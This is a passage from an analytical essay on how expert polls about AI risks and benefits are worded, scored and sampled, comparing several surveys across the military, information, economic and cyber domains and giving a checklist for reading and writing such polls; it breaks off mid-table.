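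AI models now provide another source of forecasts. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. In September the institute asked four leading models how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 6 percent, three times the median for LEAP's experts on a similar question. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how far the models' success on ordinary questions carries over to unusual kinds, such as conditional forecasts, a doubt that also applies to the human panel.

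## Putting the answers on one scale

The polls disagree about domains less than they appear to, because the pollsters defined the domains differently and asked different questions about them. The security practitioners ranked hostile misuse as the top threat and cybersecurity as the top benefit. The Delphi experts put publishers and telecoms companies in the same top group as banks and the armed forces. The foreign-policy experts worried about war and about who will receive the gains from AI.

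### What the labels cover

"Information" causes the most confusion because it covers different things in the two studies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about influence campaigns, fabricated intelligence and trust in intercepted signals, whereas the Delphi experts rated an industry that ranges from film studios to data processing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Delphi result as a sign that AI experts share practitioners' concerns about the information space. That is partly fair, since disinformation was one reason the industry scored so high. But AI-generated video can also disrupt the industry without deceiving anyone, by drawing viewers away from a broadcaster, and a forged intercept that misleads a president may not affect any publisher.

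The Delphi study has better evidence on the public, because its experts also rated how vulnerable groups of people are to each risk. They gave "affected stakeholders", a group that includes ordinary members of the public, a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Because nearly all the scores are high, a planner can learn little from them about whether disinformation threatens this group more than fraud or job losses do.

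The meaning of "national security" varies just as much. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat it as their whole subject and include disinformation in it. In MIT's definitions, it is one of 14 sectors and means the armed forces, with examples from the Air Force to the military police. Civilian intelligence agencies are not among the examples for that sector or for the rest of government, so an expert who wanted to rate the CIA had no obvious place to do it.

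Most of the other sectors are parts of the economy, and their vulnerability ratings range from finance near the top to farming and manufacturing near the bottom. A reader could quote either end of that range as the experts' view of "the economy". Cloud computing companies plausibly belong to the information industry, which is among the most vulnerable sectors, but they are also "AI infrastructure providers", which Saeri and colleagues report as the least vulnerable of seven types of organisation and people, with a median rating of 2 for most risks.

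### Where cyber belongs

Pollsters have grouped cyber with different things, so it is military in one poll, informational in another and economic in a third. Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks in the same entry as weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire has a single option for "AI-accelerated intelligence and cyberattack capabilities". The Forecasting Research Institute asked for dollar losses from cybercrime.

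Tkeshelashvili and colleagues listed enough separate answers for a reader to sort them both ways. The table compares the percentage of respondents who gave the most popular answer in each domain.

| Question to practitioners | Cyber counted as military | Cyber counted as information |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats to US national security | Military first, 72 to 51 | Military first, 72 to 51, if "adversarial misuse" stays whole |
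| Functions that could benefit most | Military first, 78 to 73 | Information first, 78 to 34 |
| Opportunities for the armed forces | Military first, 73 to 61 | Information first, with the top two answers (73 and 61) |

The benefit rankings flip depending on whether cyber counts as military or information. If it counts as military, the top military answer to the second question leads intelligence analysis by only five points, or about six people. If it counts as information, the best remaining military answer is "scientific and military innovation" at 34 percent, and even that is partly about science. The third question asked only about the armed forces, yet its two most popular answers were cyber defence and intelligence analysis. People who think AI matters most for the military and people who think it matters most for information could both cite that result.

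The funding task has the same problem. Software and cybersecurity received 22 of 100 points, and none of the other five options covered influence or intelligence, unless sensors count as intelligence. Information therefore receives either the largest share or nothing, depending on whether cybersecurity is counted as part of it.

The threat ranking holds up better, but only if "adversarial misuse", which includes cyber weapons, is kept as a single category. If three in ten of those who chose it were thinking mainly of cyber weapons, moving them out of the military share would cut it from 72 percent to about 50, roughly level with disinformation.

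Another way to compare the domains is to count how many respondents chose at least one threat in each. If cyber counts as information, between 51 and 90 percent of respondents chose disinformation, security flaws in AI systems or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. That range includes the other domain's figure of 72 percent, so either domain could be ahead on this count.

Cyber is usually best kept as its own category. It then ranks first among the benefits practitioners expect, narrowly ahead of intelligence, which shows that the military's apparent lead came from how the answers were labeled. This isn't possible with the Delphi study, because its experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a single rating.

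### Threat, benefit, vulnerability and change

The polls would measure different things even if their labels were identical. Threat questions are about what could hurt the country most, and benefit questions are about where AI could help most. Vulnerability in the Delphi study combines exposure to AI with sensitivity to harm. A probability of catastrophe covers only the worst outcomes. None of these is a measure of how much AI will transform a domain, meaning how different the domain will be from what it is today.

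Suppose AI doubles the number of software flaws that attackers find and also lets defenders fix flaws twice as fast. The number of successful break-ins might barely change, in which case experts asked about the level of cyber threat would report little difference. But attackers and defenders would both be doing almost completely different work, with different staff and budgets, and any agency that kept its old methods would quickly be in trouble.

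A small change can also have severe consequences. If governments keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, as nearly all the practitioners want, nuclear command may look much the same in 2035 as it does now. But a single false warning from an AI system could still cause the worst event of the century.

Health care shows how the measures can give different impressions of the same sector. The Delphi experts rated it highly vulnerable (a median of 4) to loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance on AI. Brandt and Segal's respondents were relatively optimistic about it, and more than half of the practitioners who described AI's promise for humanity mentioned health. These groups could all be right, since AI may change health care a great deal, for better and worse, but someone who saw only the vulnerability ratings would think of the sector mainly as a problem.

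Respondents can also expect AI to be good at something without fearing it. AI-enabled content analysis came last among the cyber capabilities that the practitioners' cyber group rated, with only 10 percent calling it a critical risk. According to Mauro's highlights from the launch event, the survey's data lead, Ritika Verma, picked this as the most unexpected result because AI models are very good at content analysis and people already use them for it. The question was about risk, so the result is less surprising if respondents answered it as asked.

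A few questions came close to measuring change. In the nuclear group, 76 percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change. In the cyber group, 88 percent expected significant or transformational gains in defence. These figures don't show that AI will change cyber more than deterrence, because "affect" is a lower bar than "significant", each group had only 42 people, and the cyber question covered only improvements.

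The closest match to transformation is the question in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's overall impact on human society, but it doesn't break that impact down by domain. Even at that level, the experts expected major effects by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale, according to a summary under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Different dates

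The Delphi experts looked ahead to September 2030, and Brandt and Segal's respondents looked ahead to 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used several time horizons in one survey: five years for improvements in cyber defence, ten years for loss of control, and 2050 for a catastrophe. They report no time horizon for the ranking of threats, so one respondent may have been thinking about next year and another about 2040.

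The date a poll asks about can change which domain ranks first, because AI reaches propagandists sooner than armies, and its effects on national output may take longer still. Experts asked only about the years to 2030 will therefore tend to rank information above the economy. The low ratings for farming and manufacturing could rise if robots improve, and 57 percent of the practitioners expected benefits from combining AI with robotics within ten years, a period that ends well after the one the Delphi study covers.

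A reader can sometimes convert two forecasts to roughly the same period. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 16 percent chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21 percent chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone over a similar five-year period.

The 16 percent should be the higher number, because it covers every kind of AI risk and fifty deaths is a far lower bar than a million. It is lower partly because the Delphi study also counted slow losses and damage to things like democracy. It also reported a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the Delphi panel being more worried. We can't rank two domains by comparing a percentage from one poll with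 a percentage from the other. It is much safer to compare the order of answers within each poll.

### Answers that nobody could choose

A domain can also rank low because the questionnaire left it out. The funding task is the clearest case, since none of its six options was economic. A practitioner who thought the best investment was in factories or retraining could not give either one any points. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also discuss no economic answer to their multiple-choice questions on threats and benefits, although over a quarter of respondents mentioned abundance or relief from work when answering in their own words. A comparison should treat the gap as missing data rather than as a zero.

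The Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire asked how productivity gains will be distributed, but not how large they will be. Someone who expects AI to add almost nothing to growth and someone who expects it to double the economy could both tick "concentrated among advanced economies". When asked about military escalation, respondents ranked four dangers, none of them economic, so they couldn't say that a fight over chip supply worried them more than autonomous weapons.

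One question in that survey did compare information risks with economic ones. It was about where institutions' failure to keep up with AI is most likely to cause instability, and the options included job disruption and democratic backsliding driven by surveillance or disinformation. Brandt and Segal list both among the top concerns, along with regulatory capture, but give no percentages in their text.

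The Delphi study included many economic risks, such as power centralisation, inequality and the devaluation of human work. When its experts could choose any of the 24 risks, power centralisation came second. Those experts weren't the practitioners, so this doesn't show what the practitioners would have chosen. But an economic risk can rank near the top when it is listed, which suggests that the missing options matter.

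The Delphi study has the opposite gap. It asked only about risks, so improvements from AI could not raise a domain's score. The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave was also about harm, but the institute has announced that the next wave will cover benefits.

### What can still be ranked

The table shows the comparison, with cyber in its own column where the polls allow it. "Not asked" means the questionnaire had no such question, and "none reported" means the published results for that measure include no such answer.

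| Measure | Military | Information | Economic | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, share placing it in their top three (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Adversarial misuse, 72 percent | Disinformation, 51 percent | None reported | Flaws in AI systems, 39 percent |
| Benefit, share choosing it (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Scientific and military innovation, 34 percent | Intelligence and early warning, 73 percent | None reported | Cybersecurity and defence, 78 percent |
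| Concern to 2030, share placing it in their top three (Saeri and colleagues) | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8 percent | Disinformation and influence, 22.1 percent | Power centralisation, 23.5 percent | Counted with weapons |
| Vulnerability, median out of 5 (Saeri and colleagues) | Armed forces, 4–5 on their main risks | Information industry, 4–5 on its main risks | Finance similarly high; farming and manufacturing 2–3 | Not a sector |
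| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic mitigations (Saeri and colleagues) | 12 percent | 10 percent or less | 11 percent | Counted with weapons |
| Direction of effect by 2035 (Brandt and Segal) | Great-power conflict more likely | Not asked | Gains mostly to advanced economies | Not asked |
| Size of change | 76 percent of the nuclear group expect an effect on deterrence | None reported | Growth of 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent a year to 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 88 percent of the cyber group expect significant or transformational gains in defence |

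The practitioners ranked hostile misuse as a greater threat than disinformation, and that order holds unless many of them were thinking of cyber weapons. They expected far more benefit in cyber and intelligence than in military innovation, and rated the first two almost equally. Neither result covers the economy.

The Delphi experts' top concerns can't be ranked with confidence. The gap between weapons and disinformation is only about 13 people out of 272, and merging two of the information risks could reverse their order. The armed forces, the information industry and finance are the most vulnerable group, with farming and manufacturing well below, but the order within that group means little.

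The military entry ranks first for catastrophe with or without mitigations. Without them, it leads power centralisation by three points and false information by about eight. With them, it leads the economic entry by one point, which is too little to base a budget on. False information does look less likely to produce the very worst outcomes, but the scale may partly explain this, because a million deaths are easier to picture than the equivalent damage to public knowledge.

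These polls can be used to rank threats or benefits, but not to rank domains by how much AI will change them. The only economic figure is a growth rate, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's separate survey of economists. The military and cyber figures are percentages of small groups of specialists, and there is no figure for information.

### Whether the domains can be separated

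A sceptic could object that this comparison rests on a false division between informational, military and economic effects. For example, a fabricated satellite image could lead a government to strike a port, causing oil prices to jump and a shipping insurer to fail. The cause would be informational, the response military and most of the harm economic. Counting the episode under one heading would be arbitrary, but counting it under all three would exaggerate the total. A country's wealth and military power are also linked over the longer term.

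The pollsters faced this problem too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put their questions on information operations in the warfare section of their survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions are linked, although their list of risks has separate labels for the two.

The objection is a good reason not to add up scores to rank domains. It is much weaker against narrower comparisons, because people still have to make separate decisions. A ministry can hire image analysts or buy air defences, and it is useful to know that practitioners rank fabricated intelligence among the worst information threats, even if the eventual damage is military.

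The most helpful step is to separate the cause of a harm from the sector it affects. The Delphi study does this by having its experts rate each of 14 sectors against each of 24 risks. Disinformation that affects the armed forces has a different rating from disinformation that affects broadcasters, so a defence planner can read along the row for disinformation to see who is exposed, or down the column for the armed forces to see what exposes them. The other polls have only one list each, so a reader has to decide whether to classify an answer like "fabricated intelligence" by its cause or its effect, and then classify every other answer the same way.

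## Checking the wording and the form of answer

Sorting answers by domain doesn't help much if a different wording would have changed them. The cleanest way to check is to split respondents at random and give each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, a large gap between the halves almost certainly comes from the wording. This works even in a convenience sample, since both halves come from the same group.

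Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) built several such comparisons into *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They collected the answers in October 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the study two years later. The survey's forecast dates are now outdated. For example, the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later, in September 2026. The wording effects are still useful because they come from how people answer questions, not from the state of AI in 2023.

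### All tasks or all occupations

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. Both groups were told to think about what is feasible, not what employers would adopt.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
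| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions produced different dates. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupation version, respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case just before answering could easily have led them to give a later date. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite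 the instructions.

The trade site PYMNTS, in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, attributed the gap to a long lag between technical feasibility and social change, although both questions were about feasibility. An editor could have written a headline about 2116 from the same survey.

An intelligence service planning its hiring could run into the same problem. Experts might say that AI will soon be able to do every task an imagery analyst does, but won't be able to replace the analyst for decades.

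Naming a cause can change answers too. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked another 661 how likely *human inability to control* advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But the median answer was 10 percent when the question named loss of control and 5 percent when it didn't, the same as in 2022. People may find an outcome more believable when the question describes how it could happen. Planners should therefore be wary of ranking a detailed scenario, such as a false warning that starts a war, against a general one.

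When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, the change made no detectable difference to how much priority respondents thought the field should get.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of answer. Half gave the number of years until they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do every task. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50 percent point came at 17 years for respondents who gave years and at 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

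The researchers don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a blend that neither half of the sample would have produced alone. One possible reason for the gap is that the years in the question suggest a normal range. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that ten is early and hesitate to give it a high probability.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, practitioners gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median for "AGI-like" systems was 2032. AI researchers gave earlier dates when asked this way than when asked for the probability within a fixed period. If the second form doubled the wait for practitioners, as it did for researchers, their median would be around 2038, but nobody has tested this. Practitioners answered the loss-of-control question in the second form, giving a probability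 for a ten-year period. Combining the two results into one timeline, with AGI in 2032 and a one-in-three chance of losing control by 2036, would therefore be a mistake.

Both forms confuse some people. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 196 respondents, about 7 percent of a technically trained sample, gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, which cannot be right. By comparison, 17 percent of the practitioners had trouble putting their years in order. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years.

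### Percentages, odds and words

Many questions about catastrophe concern very small probabilities, where the form of answer can matter far more. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes a test of this.

The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. It later showed people from the same sample about ten known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for the risks from the first survey.

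| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Second estimate is smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5 percent (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Many of these people probably had no number in mind and used whatever scale they saw to say "unlikely". It is hard to believe that their views changed that much between two questionnaires. Karger gave a similar example from an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

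The institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, so the test doesn't show that odds alone caused the drop. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. So the examples probably account for a good part of the effect. To separate the two causes, a pollster would need four randomly assigned groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

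The format of an answer may matter on its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5 percent chance as less risky than a 1-in-20 chance. Someone who wants to express mild concern may therefore choose a larger probability when writing it as a percentage than as a 1-in-X chance.

The institute had not tried the comparison on experts or superforecasters by September 2024. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups clearly outperformed educated members of the public on near-term questions, so they may be less easily swayed. LEAP's experts also gave medians as low as 0.08 percent for an AI catastrophe, which suggests they are comfortable with numbers below 1 percent. Dividing their estimates by 600,000 would be unreasonable, but even a tenfold effect would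 turn their 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 into 0.2 percent, which could change how much a government is willing to spend.

Pollsters could test which format gives more accurate answers by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger said early results from one such project suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts, though the project had only a few hundred participants at the time.

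Replacing numbers with words creates a different problem. Friedman's *Value of Precision* recounts that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". They meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought they meant the odds were favourable. A poll in which experts call an outcome "very likely" or a risk "critical" can be misunderstood in the same way. Grace and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by attaching ranges to their words, such as 10 to 40 percent for "unlikely".

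### The correction to LEAP's first report

The first LEAP report contained a subtler mistake. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The panellists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" when asked in 2030 whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best described the previous five years.

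Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted an error in the report on the LEAP survey. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by another contributor, titotal, showed that the report had mixed up three questions. The main text described the result as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described it as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", but the questionnaire asked what share of panellists would choose it.

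Consider a forecaster who believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

1. **The probability of rapid progress** is 23 percent.
2. **The probability that "rapid" wins the panel's vote** depends on how well the panel judges. Suppose, as titotal does, that "rapid" has a 90 percent chance of winning if progress really is rapid and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The first case contributes 21 points (23 percent of 90) and the second contributes 15 (77 percent of 20), so the answer is 36 percent.
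3. **The share of panellists who choose "rapid"** depends on how united they are. Suppose 70 percent choose it when it wins and 10 percent when it loses. The average, weighted by the 36 and 64 percent chances of those results, is about 32 percent.

The same beliefs give answers of 23, 36 and 32 percent, so a reader can't tell from a published 23 percent what the experts believed. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

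The best answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average, 32. If it penalised the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be the median, which is 10 in this example because the forecaster thinks "rapid" will probably lose.

Probably few panellists worked through this. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what panellists had to provide. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

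The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, saying that a prediction about a future vote can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Karger added that even a stubborn expert can give useful information by predicting what colleagues will think. The institute said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

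That seems fair for the report as a whole, since this was one question out of 18. But it was the closest the survey came to asking whether AI will transform the world soon, and readers were likely to quote it. The correction fixed the description of the question, but it's still unclear which question each panellist answered. titotal suggests asking panellists for their own probability as well as a prediction of the panel's verdict. The first answer shows what the expert believes, and the organisers can score the second.

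### How to count a top three

Pollsters who ask for the three greatest threats also have to decide how to add up the answers. Suppose ten officials rank their top three as follows.

| Officials | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Autonomous weapons | Cyberattacks | Disinformation |
| 3 | Cyberattacks | Job losses | Disinformation |
| 2 | Job losses | Disinformation | Autonomous weapons |
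| 1 | Autonomous weapons | Job losses | Cyberattacks |

One pollster counts how many officials put each threat anywhere in their top three. A second gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. A third counts only first places.

| Threat | In the top three | Points | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | **9** | 11 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 8 | **18** | 3 |
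| Autonomous weapons | 7 | 17 | **5** |
| Job losses | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Each method has a different winner. Disinformation is in nine of the ten lists, but mostly at the bottom, so it comes last on points. The result also depends on the points system, which assumes that a first place is worth three times as much as a third. With five points for a first place instead of three, autonomous weapons would beat cyberattacks by 27 to 24.

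The first method suits a planner who wants to know which threats most officials would support acting on. First-place rankings are more useful for predicting what officials would fight for if they could fund only one thing.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72 percent of respondents listed adversarial misuse and 51 percent listed disinformation, but misuse might not come first if answers were scored by rank. If misuse averaged 1.5 points from each person who listed it and disinformation averaged 2.5, disinformation would lead by about 128 points to 108 for every 100 respondents. That would take a big difference in average rank, so misuse probably would still come first, but smaller percentage gaps could easily reverse.

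A pollster can also ask for a separate rating of each threat. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers to rate eleven scenarios this way. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. The figure was 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality.

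Those researchers put information ahead of weapons, while the practitioners did the reverse. This may be partly because a researcher could rate every threat highly, while a practitioner could rank only three. The two groups also had different jobs and answered almost three years apart. "Concern" is ambiguous too, since people may call a threat concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

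### Option order, "unsure" and missing answers

The institute showed its practitioners every list in the same order, so its data can't show how much an item's position affected the result. If half of them had seen each list in reverse, the institute could have estimated the effect by comparing the two halves.

The published percentages also depend on whether pollsters offer "unsure" as an answer and how they count it. On US–China escalation, 54 percent of the practitioners expected AI to raise the risk, but leaving out everyone who didn't pick a direction would raise that share to 89 percent. On how AI would change war, leaving out the 32 percent who were unsure would raise the share expecting new great-power conflict from 23 to 34 percent.

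Both ways of counting are valid. The larger figures describe people who have a view, and the smaller ones describe the whole group, including people whom events or a good briefing might still persuade. But removing the "no opinion" option from the questionnaire, instead of removing those answers afterwards, would make people without a view guess or skip the question, and nobody could tell their guesses from real opinions.

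A list of answers can also leave out the one a respondent wants to give. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that LEAP's three scenarios had no "none of these" option. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was far too optimistic, since it had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the slow scenario looks less ambitious than it did. Leaving out the option was still a flaw, because readers couldn't tell from the results how many panellists expected less progress than the slow scenario described.

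### A checklist for readers and writers of polls

Someone reading a published poll can check the following.

1. **Find the full question**, including its definitions, its examples and whatever came just before it. If the organisers haven't published it, give small differences no weight.
2. **Compare the question with the headline.** A probability, a share of respondents and a prediction of how others will vote are different things, even when all three are 23 percent.
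3. **See whether respondents gave a year or a probability.** Don't compare dates across the two forms.
4. **Look at the lowest answer on offer.** A box marked "under 1 percent" holds both people who think 1 in 150 and people who think one in a million.
5. **Recalculate the result** with and without the "unsure" answers.
6. **Check how the pollster counted rankings**, and whether the order of the options varied.
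7. **Look for a second wording.** A result that holds under both is much stronger evidence than a bigger majority under one.

Someone writing a poll can prevent many of these problems, mostly at modest cost.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of options | Stops list position from favouring one item | Almost nothing online, but interviewers need several versions of each list; unsuitable for scales that run from low to high |
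| Split wording | Measures how far the answer depends on the question | Halves the number of people per version |
| Pilot interviews | Reveal misread questions before the survey opens | Staff time and a few experts who may then be unavailable for the survey; six interviews at $150 each would cost $900 in fees |
| Numbers attached to words | Give "likely" or "severe" one meaning | A line of text per question |
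| "Unsure" and "none of these" | Separate real opinions from forced guesses | Fewer usable answers |
| A direct question beside one that can be scored | Separates what experts believe from what they think the panel will decide | One extra question per topic, so fewer topics |

Splitting respondents between two wordings loses the most precision in small polls. With 111 respondents, each version would have about 55, and results from two equivalent wordings could differ by up to 19 points through chance alone. With the 42 people in the practitioners' cyber group, the difference could be about 30 points. A small poll should therefore split only its most important question, and only to detect a large effect. Keeping 111 people on each version, at $150 per completed form, would have cost the institute about $16,650 more and required another 111 willing officials, who would probably have been harder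 to find than the money.

Pilot interviews are more worthwhile at that size. Saeri and colleagues changed their dollar threshold for catastrophe after a pilot with only six experts. A pollster who finds a mistake later may have to run the survey again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of AI researchers that had to be rerun in a corrected version five months later.

Correcting a question in a repeated survey may also make the new answers impossible to compare with the old ones. Grace and colleagues used 40 years as the longest period in the question about every task, but 50 years elsewhere. The difference came from a mistake in an earlier edition, and they kept it for consistency. With a sample as large as theirs, a pollster can give a random half the old wording and the rest the corrected wording. This preserves the comparison with earlier editions and measures how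 much the mistake changed the answers.

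## Checking who was asked

Different groups of experts can give different answers even to a carefully worded question. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, 54 percent of respondents expected many actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 46 percent expected only a few. Brandt and Segal also broke these forecasts down by age, and a majority of a younger panel could well have expected only a few.

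### Age in the CFR survey

| Age | Respondents | Expect concentration | Share of the three groups | Share of an imagined younger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61 percent | 29 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53 percent | 29 percent | 40 percent |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32 percent | 42 percent | 20 percent |

About 40 people in the youngest group, 34 in the middle group and 30 in the oldest expected concentration. That makes 104 out of 224, or 46 percent, the same share as in the full sample.

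If CFR had recruited the younger panel in the last column and each age group had answered as before, the share expecting concentration would have been 0.4 × 61 + 0.4 × 53 + 0.2 × 32 = 52 percent. The change in ages alone would have let a journalist write that most experts expect a few actors to keep control of frontier AI. If the two younger groups are the same size, a majority expects concentration whenever people aged 65 and over make up less than 28 percent of the panel.

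The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is much too large to be due to chance. The 52 percent figure is less certain, because with groups this small it could easily be off by seven points either way. So a younger panel might not have had a majority for concentration, but the 54 to 46 split is still poor evidence of what foreign-policy experts in general believe.

Age may also be a proxy for experience or knowledge. Older respondents began their careers when only large organisations had computers, and have since watched computing spread to everyone. Younger ones may work more closely with the few leading AI companies, or know more about what it costs to train a model. Brandt and Segal asked how familiar respondents were with AI and how often they used language models (55 percent did so daily at work), but they didn't publish the forecasts broken down by either answer.

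Familiarity with AI alone probably can't explain the gap between the youngest and oldest respondents. About 39 percent of all respondents rated their familiarity at four or five out of five. Suppose, using invented figures, that this share was 60 percent in the youngest group and 20 percent in the oldest. Familiarity would then explain the whole gap only if about 90 percent of the people familiar with AI expected concentration, compared with 18 percent of the rest, and a difference that large is hard to believe.

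Younger respondents' forecast deserves more weight from a planner if they expect concentration because they know more about how companies build frontier models. If the age groups are just thinking of different historical examples, the planner has no obvious reason to prefer either forecast.

There is also no correct mix of ages to aim for. Pollsters can weight a survey of the public to match the census, but nobody keeps a census of foreign-policy experts. Pew Research Center had the same problem with *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 1,013 American AI experts with 5,410 ordinary adults. Pew weighted the public's answers but not the experts'.

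Gender made about as much difference in that survey as age did in CFR's. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Overall, 56 percent did, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. At those rates, the figure for a panel with equal numbers of men and women would have been just below 50 percent. In the CFR survey, 68 percent of those who gave their gender were men, and Brandt and Segal don't report whether women's forecasts differed from men's.

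### Profession

LEAP provides some evidence that experts' forecasts about AI differ little by profession, although many people would expect profession to matter more than age, with economists sceptical and employees of AI companies enthusiastic. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on 68 forecasts. Comparing each of the six possible pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers concluded that there were no systematic differences between the professions.

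The extra 12 are weak evidence because the comparisons overlap. The same people answered many of the questions, and someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 usually gives a high one for 2030 too, so a single difference can appear in several comparisons.

A bigger limitation, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, is that the groups are small. If two groups of 70 people answered a yes-or-no question, their results would have to differ by about 17 points to count as significant. LEAP could therefore easily miss a ten-point gap between economists and industry staff, though it would probably have caught one as large as the age gap in the CFR survey.

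The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economy similarly found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. The median respondent in each of the five groups, including the public, expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year.

Profession may matter less than people assume because the organisers chose specialists in AI from each field. An economist who studies AI reads many of the same papers and uses the same products as a computer scientist, and may have more in common with that computer scientist than with an economist who studies farm prices. We therefore can't infer from the LEAP result what economists as a whole think, and we can infer even less about generals or intelligence analysts, who were not among the four groups.

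Profession seems to matter more on questions of trust or policy. Pew Research Center found that 60 percent of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 39 percent of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. In the survey on the economy, 72 percent of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 14 percent supported a job guarantee, while the public favoured both kinds of policy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, the practitioners' views on regulation and red lines may therefore depend more on who answered than their forecasts do.

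How people came to the subject can also matter more than their job title. More than a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of specialists how likely machines would be, if they reached human level, to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of that (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
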